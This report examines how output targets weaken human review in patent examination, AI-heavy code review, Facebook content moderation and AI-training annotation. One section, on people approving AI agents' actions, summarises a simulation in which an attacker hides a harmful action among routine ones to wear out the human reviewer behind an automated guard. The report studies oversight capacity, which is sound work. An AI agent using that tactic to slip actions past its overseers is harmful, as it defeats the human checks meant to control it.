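Patent records let researchers compare how the same examiner decided cases before and after a target tightened, because the United States Patent and Trademark Office cuts the time examiners get for each application whenever it promotes them. Nobody outside the insurers can yet make that comparison for insurance reviewers. A second before-and-after record comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The two records seem to conflict on whether faster work lets more errors through.

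A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so the examiner must grant the patent unless they can find and state a reason to refuse. Although people write the applications, the examiner's position resembles that of someone approving AI output, and a rejection is like an override.

Many of those grounds come from the *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one document that describes it. Rejecting it as obvious usually takes longer, because the examiner has to find several sources that together describe it and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

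### How the patent office credits output

Examiners earn up to two "counts" per application. The first decision letter earns 1.25 and later steps earn up to 0.5 each, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The patent office (USPTO) sets the hours allowed for this work, giving more for complex technologies and less to senior staff. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) lists a factor for each pay grade, including 0.55 at GS-5, 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. An examiner's allotment is the standard hours divided by this factor, so a fishing-lure application gets 30.2 hours at GS-5, 16.6 at GS-12 and about 12.3 at GS-14.

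An examiner's output score is calculated much like the one reporters inferred for Cigna's doctors, except that only hours spent examining count as time worked. An examiner who takes 20% longer than the allotted time scores 83%, which the patent office now rates as unacceptable.

Experienced examiners should be quicker, so giving them less time need not reduce quality unless the office cuts more time than their experience saves.

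### What examiners did after promotion

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million applications decided by about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after each promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so the mix of applications an examiner receives should change little after a promotion.

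| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) | Same comparison, holding years of experience constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
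| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. They also appear to have searched less at higher grades. Examiners found about 55% of the prior art listed on granted patents, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 points with experience held constant. This share is a crude measure of searching, partly because it leaves out rejected applications.

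Higher pay is unlikely to explain why grant rates rise after promotion. Examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing time per application, and their grant rates eventually fell while they stayed in the same grade. From their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were more than 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Lighter supervision is a more serious alternative, because the last two promotions let examiners sign more decisions alone. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Obviousness rejections fell the most, as one would expect if examiners were short of time.

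The extra patents may still have been valid, since junior examiners might have been rejecting good inventions and become more accurate as they were promoted. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved 44% of the American patents in this group. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7.

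That drop is an average across the extra patents and many that the examiners would have granted anyway. If the extra patents are about a quarter of those GS-14 examiners grant, as the larger estimate in the table implies, both foreign offices must have approved them roughly 27 points less often than the rest. This assumes that grant rates rose similarly for inventions with foreign applications. Borderline patents would look weaker than average even if junior examiners had been too strict, so the comparison cannot show how strict examiners should be. Frakes and Wasserman infer that grants were invalid by assuming that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. They acknowledge that their evidence shows the extra patents are more questionable, whether or not each one was invalid.

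Their later work, summarized on the legal review site Jotwell, strengthens the inference with evidence from challenges to US patents. They also found that applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by hurried examiners. Time pressure therefore seems to have increased missed errors without a matching rise in false overrides.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7. Applicants would wait longer unless the office hired more examiners. Jotwell reports a later estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that extra examination effort would cost $660 million a year but save more than $900 million in application and litigation costs.

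### Quality scores and the 2026 performance plan

GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, who said they put output ahead of quality. They can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. A former official told Congress in 2014 that an examiner "never got fired for doing bad quality work" as long as there was plenty of it. Examiners in every group described working unpaid hours or during paid leave to meet their goals. Some may therefore be able to review carefully only by using their own time, which the output figures would not show.

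The office also scored quality, but weakly. Supervisors checked at least two of each examiner's decisions per quarter, about 6% of the total, and did not have to choose them at random. For examiners at GS-12 and above, the error rate was the number of checked decisions with a clear error divided by all the decisions the examiner had issued, checked or not. An examiner who made a clear error in every checked decision could therefore have an error rate of about 6% and still pass.

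In October 2025 the office raised the output required for a "fully successful" rating from 95% to 100% of an examiner's goal. It also raised the factor for GS-15, its top examiner grade, from 1.35 to 1.45. Together, these changes cut by about 12% the time a GS-15 examiner can spend on an application and still get that rating.

Quality and output now each count for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%, while managing deadlines fell from 30% to 10%. Supervisors must check at least four of each examiner's decisions in depth every quarter. They also briefly check every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out. Examiners now get credit for one interview with the applicant per round of examination, unless a supervisor approves more. The patent office said in July that second interviews remain available, after many patent lawyers had read the change as a cap, according to Snell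 & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026).

USPTO also cut the credit for examining applications with claims that another country's patent office has already found allowable, from 2 counts to 1.5. About 8,500 applications a year fall into this group. An employer could similarly give reviewers less time to check an AI recommendation than to judge a case from scratch. This would save time when the recommendation is right, but reviewers would have less time to catch errors.

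The USPTO had reason to want more output, since its *Congressional Budget justifications* reported a backlog of over 800,000 unexamined applications. By April 2026, it was issuing more first decisions than it received new applications in the fiscal year, for the first time in nearly a decade (USPTO, 2026). *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reported that some examiners expected quality to slip. The smaller backlog doesn't show whether quality slipped.

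Better search tools could let examiners find the same prior art in less time. By September 2023, examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries using AI features that look for similar documents. But in surveys that year, they said the AI tools made their work take longer and were not yet useful. GAO found that the patent office tracked how often examiners used the tools but did not test whether the tools helped them find better prior art. The office had also increased examination time by an average of 9% in 2019. Decisions that broke patentability rules later fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal 2023, but the office had not rigorously tested whether the extra time was the cause.

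### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

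The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He et al. attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the rest also came from AI.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

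For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. If reviewers had read everything as closely as before, their comments would probably have risen with their workload, although an approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found no problems.

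He et al. had records of when each review began and when the code merged, but not of how long anyone spent reading. After the target took effect, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments. This is compatible with the overall fall in commenting because the comparison is between pull requests from the same month, which all competed for the same reviewers.

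Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and fell to 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered because more changes bypassed commented review.

### What a revert rate misses

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI. Any of three explanations would be good news for the company: AI code may have been as good as the code it replaced, the AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer caught, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the problems that lead to reverts.

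A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. If an engineer repairs the fault with a new pull request, the revert rate stays the same. The rate also misses undiscovered security holes and working code that nobody understands well enough to modify later. Growing volume can also keep the rate low, because reverts of last month's code are divided by this month's larger total.

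Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests in the same analysis. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They did check whether developers returned to fix their own AI-labelled changes. Within a week, developers who made such changes were 5.3 points more likely to open a fix in the same part of the code base, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of errors.

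### People approving the actions of AI agents

Many developers now oversee AI agents that edit files and run commands, stopping to ask permission for some actions. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper's evidence about people comes from other studies and developers' own accounts. In one of those studies, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

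If each request uses up some attention, asking a person about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. An automated guard scores the risk of each action and sends the riskier ones to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one on the nth review is

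1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions is 60% by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward. On a test set of 125 actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% through, the lowest figure for that capacity. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

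An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a harmful action among routine ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26% held off the attack until about 100 routine actions, after which its reviewer began to tire too.

These results depend on the fatigue Turan assumed, and the formula does not account for rest. Two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking, which is probably far more than a developer sees in an ordinary day. Turan also measured how well three AI personas, acting as reviewers, agreed on what was risky. Experiments on radiologists' reading speed have tested hurried human reviewers directly, though in a different job.

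The software company's records describe real people, and the steady three commented reviews a month fit a limited attention budget. The records don't show that reviewers were tired, since they may simply have had no more time. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and automatic approval handle some changes, much as Turan's better guards keep routine actions away from people. Whether that helps depends on how well the system chooses changes that people can safely skip, and He and colleagues did not measure this.

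### Why the two settings point different ways

In both the patent and software studies, reviewers scrutinized work less closely. Promoted examiners relied less on the rejections that take longest, and code reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes. The studies differ on whether more errors got through, and much of the difference comes from how each could detect errors. Frakes and Wasserman had other patent offices' decisions on the same inventions. The software researchers, He and colleagues, had no independent second review and relied on problems that somebody had noticed and acted on.

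A court ruling that a patent is invalid is the closest equivalent of a revert. According to GAO, there were about 3,900 patent lawsuits in 2024, while the patent office granted about 365,000 patents that fiscal year. Courts find around 40% of litigated patents invalid, but most weak patents probably never reach a court. Court rulings alone would therefore make hurried examination look much less harmful than the comparison with foreign offices does.

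The actual harm may also have been smaller in software. AI reviewers covered most changes as human review decreased, and a company can fix faulty code quickly, while a patent can last 20 years.

The targets also applied to different people. The patent office scored its examiners, while the software company counted the changes each developer wrote and merged, and set no target for review speed. A developer could still spend a day reviewing a colleague's code, but it would add nothing to their own count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people in this position will shift effort towards the work that is counted.

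Neither study measured who left. Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with themselves, which separates the effect of incentives from the effect of who stays or gets promoted. In one of their checks, examiners who rose quickly tended to grant fewer patents than those who rose slowly, after accounting for grade. The office was therefore promoting relatively strict examiners faster and then giving them less time per application.

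An examiner told GAO that people who miss their output goals are "gone from the job", and the patent office expected about 655 examiners to leave in fiscal 2026. Neither fact shows whether those who leave find more or fewer errors than those who stay. At the software company, the 246 developers active both before the target and in April 2026 increased their output by about as much as the whole group, so turnover does not explain the doubling in output. The study by He and colleagues did not compare the reviewers who left with those who stayed.

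## Content moderators scored on agreement with auditors

Patent examiners told GAO that output came before quality, but Facebook told the companies that moderate its posts to put quality first. It measured quality with a score it called "accuracy", which was the rate at which moderators' decisions matched an auditor's.

In the best-documented cases, from 2017 to 2020, human auditors judged human moderators, who reviewed posts that users or software had flagged. An employer could use the same method to score people who check AI decisions, and it would have the same weaknesses.

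### One picture, from queue to audit

Christopher Gray began moderating Facebook posts in Dublin in 2017 for CPL Resources, an outsourcing company. Contractors like CPL employed most of Facebook's roughly 15,000 moderators. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* (Barrett, 2020) describes one picture Gray reviewed, which showed a baby with closed eyes and limp arms, and an adult's foot pressing on its chest. Gray could ignore a post, delete it or mark it as disturbing, which put a warning over it. He thought the picture showed a violent death and deleted it.

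An auditor at CPL disagreed with Gray's decision to delete the picture. The two argued at length over whether there was enough evidence that the baby was dead, and the auditor would not back down. The picture went back up, and Gray's deletion counted as an error.

Moderators also had to pick the reason for each decision from a long menu, and a wrong reason counted as an error even if the post deserved removal. Someone who deleted a death threat but filed it under bullying could be marked down as much as someone who left it up. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, an industry body, lists wrong reasons separately from missed violations and needless removals in its *Metrics for Content Moderation*, partly because a missed violation that risks serious physical harm can matter more than several needless removals.

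### Fifty decisions out of 1,500

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) gives the fullest account of how these scores are calculated. It draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which moderated content for Facebook in Phoenix. All are identified by pseudonyms. One of them, Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of these for review by a Cognizant auditor, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel. Facebook's own staff then checked some of the auditor's decisions.

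The target in Phoenix was 95%, so a moderator with 50 audited decisions could make at most two errors. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) reports that Cognizant's site in Tampa had a 98% target, which allows one error in 50 decisions, and that many moderators apparently could not meet it. Barrett gives 98% as Facebook's general goal for its sites.

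A sample of 50 makes the score very noisy. The table shows how often moderators would miss each target in one week, depending on how often the auditor would agree with them across all their decisions.

| Agreement if the auditor checked every decision | Chance of missing a 95% target in a week | Chance of missing a 98% target in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 98% | 8% | 26% |
| 97% | 19% | 44% |
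| 96% | 32% | 60% |
| 92% | 77% | 92% |

A moderator whose true agreement rate is 96% would miss the 95% target about one week in three, and would have a 79% chance of missing it at least once in four weeks. A moderator at 92% would meet it in nearly a quarter of weeks. Pooling four weeks of samples, a total of 200 audited decisions, would reduce the 96% moderator's chance of missing the target only to 18%.

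Disputed calls can also change a moderator's score. Suppose a moderator makes one plain mistake in 50 decisions, and the auditor reads a vague rule differently in two others. The score is 94%, but it rises to 96% if the auditor accepts the moderator's decision in one of the two disputed cases.

### Getting the point back

Moderators could appeal to the auditor, which they called "getting the point back". They had good reason to appeal every time, since the auditor decided what counted as an error. Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a subject-matter expert, a more senior contractor, to approve each one first.

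Clifford Jeudy, who moderated in Tampa, told Barrett that he got an estimated two-thirds of his errors overturned. If he started with six errors in 50, that would have raised his score from 88% to 96%. Either the auditors were often wrong or they often gave in, and either way the final score depended heavily on how hard a moderator argued.

Cognizant forbade moderators to lobby auditors, but two former auditors told Newton it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, said that moderators tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year, sometimes waiting by his car, and that he began bringing a gun to work. A former Tampa moderator described shouting and occasional fist fights over audits. Moderators could better protect their scores by asking an expert before deciding, but this took time.

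Cognizant gave low scorers coaching and a remedial programme before dismissing them. Three former moderators told Newton that this was often a pretext for getting rid of people. Moderators could take disputed errors to Facebook for a final decision, but some reportedly lost their jobs before Facebook reached their appeals. In Dublin, Gray and another CPL moderator, Sean Burke, said the company told them it was letting them go because their accuracy had fallen to the mid-90s. Gray later sued CPL and Facebook over psychological harm, so he has an interest in the dispute. CPL declined to discuss its work for Facebook.

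### When the auditor or the rule is wrong

Many errors were probably real. Facebook issued guidance almost daily, and six Phoenix employees told Newton they had made mistakes after seeing an outdated post at the top of their feed. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. A moderator who missed the second message misapplied the current rule, even if the employer was mostly to blame.

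Auditors can misapply rules too. If the moderator applied the rule correctly, the moderator's score still drops, and only an appeal can restore it. If both make the same mistake, nobody notices. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. He said that if he and the auditor both allowed a post openly selling heroin, the decision counted as correct.

A moderator may also apply a rule correctly while believing the rule is bad. Miguel left up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised. He found it offensive, but Facebook's policy did not then protect autism as it protected race and gender. He would have lost a point for deleting the post. That penalty would have been reasonable, because another user's identical post might have reached a moderator who followed the rule, and stayed up. Miguel needed a way to apply the rule and also report that it was wrong. Every moderator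 Newton asked about this said Cognizant's managers discouraged staff from raising issues with Facebook.

Moderators and auditors sometimes work from rules that don't match the company's actual policy. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, examined the removal of an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Facebook had written guidance that allowed such discussion but had misplaced it for three years. A moderator who left a similar post up during that time would have been right under Facebook's policy, but an auditor working from the same incomplete files could have marked the decision as an error.

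In its response to the Board, Facebook said the guidance was part of additional resources meant to reduce personal interpretation, and had never been among the questions that lead moderators to a decision. Moderators' answers to those questions also helped train Facebook's automated systems, so a misreading that moderators and auditors share can end up in the software.

### Why a platform would still score agreement

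Similar posts should get similar decisions, whichever moderator reviews them. Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, told Barrett that the company wrote detailed rules to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. Facebook had more than 20 moderation sites, and users and software flagged over three million items a day. Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong. Barrett calculates that at that rate they would make 300,000 mistakes a day. The Oversight Board later estimated that Meta attempted about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million daily mistakes.

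Audits also guard against moderators whose judgement has drifted. Several moderators in Phoenix told Newton that colleagues had started to believe the conspiracy videos they were reviewing. Checking moderators' decisions against written rules is a sensible precaution, but auditors can hold false beliefs too, and one at the site was telling people that the Earth is flat.

Facebook asked an independent group of experts in measurement, statistics and criminology to assess its methods. According to Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Facebook's own summary of the findings, the group found the accuracy audit well designed "if executed as described". The moderators' complaints are mostly about how the audit was carried out, so they don't contradict this finding.

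A platform can measure consistency more directly by sending the same post to several moderators and counting how often they disagree and how often each departs from the majority. TSPA says that vague policies, differences in training and uneven experience all lower consistency. If moderators at every site disagree about posts under one rule, rewriting the rule will probably help more than coaching the people who lost points on it.

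### Speed without quotas

In December 2018 Facebook said that its reviewers had no quotas, that their pay did not depend on how much they reviewed, and that it encouraged them to take the time they needed. But Gray told Barrett that CPL's team leaders set daily "game plans" and an average handle time of 30 to 60 seconds, which meant 600 to 800 items a shift.

Valera Zaicev, another CPL moderator, first worked in Facebook's own Dublin building on posts from the former Soviet republics. He had to review 60 to 80 a day and could consult Facebook staff who knew the region. After CPL moved him to another building, his target rose to 350 a day and his supervisors did not know the region's slurs or extremist groups. He said quality fell, and that moderators under such pressure tend to leave up posts that perhaps should come down.

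Both men describe work done mostly or entirely before Facebook's statement. Newton's account of Phoenix, published two months after the statement, is technically consistent with it because Miguel had no quota. But Miguel handled up to 400 posts a day, and managers asked him to explain himself when the number fell into the 200s, so a moderator would have had trouble telling this arrangement from a quota.

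Dwoskin's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* reports that Facebook also told its contractors not to press moderators to meet quotas. Moderators working for Accenture in Austin replied that constant measurement of their accuracy put them under just as much pressure. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company was trying to balance moderators' well-being, quality and productivity so that it could answer users' reports quickly. Speed is a fair concern, because reports of suicide threats or child abuse can't wait long.

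### Who lost their jobs

No public evidence links accuracy scores to the loss of better moderators. Gray's and Burke's cases show that a score could end a moderator's job, but nobody has independently reviewed their decisions or those of the colleagues who stayed. The dispute over Gray's picture shows only that he and an auditor read the evidence differently. The scores may just as easily have removed careless moderators.

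Departures are hard to interpret because the work itself drove people out. Chloe and Randy, two Phoenix employees Newton describes, left after about a year with symptoms of trauma, and Randy also felt unsafe. Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president responsible for outsourced moderation, told Barrett that few moderators left, but the company would not give the turnover rate. Barrett's impression was that moderators rarely lasted more than a year or two.

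Cognizant cannot have dismissed every moderator who missed the 95% target. The Phoenix site's overall score never stayed at 95% for long and was about 92% when Newton wrote. If a typical moderator scored near that average, most would have missed the target in most weeks. Managers must therefore have chosen whom to act against, which leaves some room for the favouritism that a numerical score is supposed to prevent. Any study of who left would need data on those managers' decisions as well as the scores.

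### Moderation in 2025 and 2026

Far fewer people now do this work for Meta. Telus, its contractor in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 workers in 2025 after the contract ended. A minority union has asked a court to annul the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Israel (2026) reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that cuts at TikTok and Meta affect hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, as the platforms turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere. Layoffs on this scale can't be used to judge individual scores, because they include both good and bad moderators.

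In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, large language models have already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Some employees have warned that the models are also blocking harmless posts. The models could be making these new errors even if they make fewer errors overall.

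People still make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This is a good use of scarce reviewers, but it makes an agreement target set before the change harder to meet. Suppose auditors agree with a moderator on 99% of easy posts and 85% of hard ones. If 70% of the queue is easy, the moderator scores about 95%. If software filters out most easy posts, leaving a queue that is only 30% easy, the same moderator scores about 89%.

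It is not publicly known whether contractors have adjusted their targets for this. Meta has recently explained how it measures the platform, but not how individual reviewers perform against targets. The usual industry metrics, including review time, error rate and overturned decisions, probably still apply to individual reviewers.

There is no public evidence that moderators are now scored against AI labels. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates the share of its removals that were correct by having people label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties. By contrast, a Phoenix moderator's job could depend on one auditor's reading. Meta's estimate covers only posts it acted on, so it leaves out violations that everyone missed. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) also describes Meta as keeping human experts in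 charge of evaluating its AI systems.

The human labels used as a reference can also shift. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded more nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram, and more bullying on Facebook. In a passage quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples. If auditors' standards shift in the same way, a moderator's score can change even when the moderator decides cases the same way.

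Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A model trained on those decisions can learn the reviewers' mistakes, and a test against similar human labels would count the shared mistakes as correct.

AI can also find violations that people miss. In early tests, Meta's newer systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The AI also recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless to a person reviewing the account. An auditor would probably have agreed with that reviewer, so the miss would not have lowered the reviewer's agreement score.

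## Annotation workers scored on consensus and time

Moderators' decisions become training data as a by-product, but AI developers also pay people specifically to produce it. These *annotators*, or raters, label images and text, compare two chatbot answers, score an answer for accuracy and tone, or rewrite a bad one. Developers use the results to train and test models. Millions of people do such work by the hour or by the piece, according to a letter to AI companies from Senator Markey's office (2023). A rater who marks a chatbot's answer as wrong does something close to an override, although the mark usually affects later versions of the model rather than the answer itself.

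Most raters work for vendors such as GlobalLogic, Telus and Appen. Vendors time them, compare their ratings with other people's, and give them test questions with known answers. A Telus rater described weekly quality-control tasks that used such questions in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. Someone has to settle the answer to a test question in advance, but comparing raters only requires several people to rate the same item.

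### One expert among five raters

Suppose five raters check a chatbot answer that contains a subtle error. Four typical raters each have a 20% chance of noticing it, and the fifth, an expert, has a 90% chance. The vendor takes the majority's verdict as correct, so a flag from the expert counts as right only if at least two of the other four also flag the answer. The probability of that is

1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.18.

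The other 82% of the expert's correct flags count as disagreement. The majority catches about 17% of these errors, slightly fewer than a typical rater catches alone.

The calculation assumes that each rater notices such an error independently of the others, but real raters tend to notice the same easy errors. If the typical raters noticed half of the errors 40% of the time and never noticed the other half, two or more of them would back the expert's correct flags about 26% of the time.

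To see how this affects a rater's overall score, suppose 5% of answers contain a subtle error and the expert and typical raters each wrongly flag 2% of sound answers. In the last row of the table, someone who approves everything replaces one typical rater.

| | Errors caught | Agreement with the majority on answers with an error | Agreement with the majority on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 26% | 94.4% |
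| Typical rater | 20% | 81% | 97.2% |
| Rater who never flags anything | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |

A GlobalLogic rater in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected 97% accuracy. If a vendor measured accuracy by consensus, the expert in this example would miss that target and the other two would meet it.

Consensus works much better when most raters can see the error. If the typical raters noticed it 60% of the time, at least two of them would back the expert's flag 82% of the time, and the majority would catch 79% of the errors. Adding raters helps in that case, but it makes the majority even less likely to catch errors that typical raters usually miss.

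Whether a panel catches an error therefore depends heavily on who is on it. GlobalLogic's instructions for rating Google's Gemini once told raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. In late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, AWU-CWA and TechEquity report. Someone who can't check a proof can still judge whether the explanation is clear, so the new rule produces useful ratings that the old one lost. But it also puts more raters on the panel who can't spot a technical error. If all five raters noticed the error 90% of the time, a rater who correctly flagged it would have the support of at least two others in more than 99% of cases.

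### What consensus removes cheaply

Some raters click at random to collect the pay. On yes-or-no questions, they agree with the majority about half the time. A random clicker has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 40 of 50 tasks, while an honest rater would almost always do so on routine items. A vendor can therefore identify random clickers within a day without knowing any of the correct answers.

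The duplicate ratings are affordable when wages are low. Five five-minute ratings cost $6.25 at $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, and at $150 the same five ratings cost $62.50. Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar platforms recruit coders, lawyers and investment bankers to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Little is public about how these platforms score individual specialists, but the cost gives them a reason to have one reviewer check the work instead of a panel.

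That reviewer may know less than the specialist. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down the worker's response. The worker could appeal, but said managers often preferred raters to raise their average by submitting more good work instead, because appeals took labour. This is one worker's account, and the reviewer may have been right. Still, the managers' advice makes sense only if they care more about the average than about whether the worker or the reviewer was right.

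Consensus scoring is much weaker against raters who let a chatbot do the job. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors lost their work on OpenAI projects for using AI this way. Internal rules ban ChatGPT, Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). If three of five raters paste the question into the same chatbot, they will tend to agree and form the majority. An honest rater who spots the chatbot's mistake then loses a point for disagreeing with them.

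### Estimating who is reliable

A vendor can improve on counting votes by estimating how reliable each rater is. The statisticians Dawid and Skene developed a method for this in 1979, for cases where several clinicians assess the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. For a yes-or-no judgement, the method estimates each rater's catch rate and false-flag rate from the pattern of agreement among raters.

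A simple version starts by treating the majority's verdicts as true. It works out each rater's two rates on that basis, then uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong. Those probabilities replace the majority's verdicts, and the method repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If p is the share of answers with an error, the odds that a particular answer is wrong are

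p/(1 − p) × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅.

For a rater who flagged the answer, r is the catch rate divided by the false-flag rate. For a rater who did not, r is (1 − catch rate) divided by (1 − false-flag rate). In the example, a flag from the expert multiplies the odds by 45, and a flag from a typical rater multiplies them by 10. When a typical rater doesn't flag the answer, the odds are only multiplied by 0.82, because typical raters miss most errors.

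Once the method has the right rates, it calculates a 51% probability that an answer is wrong if only the expert flags it, and 93% if one typical rater flags it too. Majority voting would pass the answer in both cases. If two typical raters flag the answer and the expert doesn't, the probability is only 26%, so the method can distinguish between two panels with the same vote count.

It has to learn the expert's quality first. Measured against the majority's verdicts, the expert initially seems to flag 5.6% of sound answers, when the true figure is 2%. Later rounds can correct this because other raters are more likely to share the expert's flag when the error is real. At least one of the other four also flags the answer 59% of the time when the expert flags a real error, compared with 8% when the expert flags a sound answer. The vendor needs a lot of data to detect this difference, since a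 rater who has checked 200 answers has seen only about ten errors.

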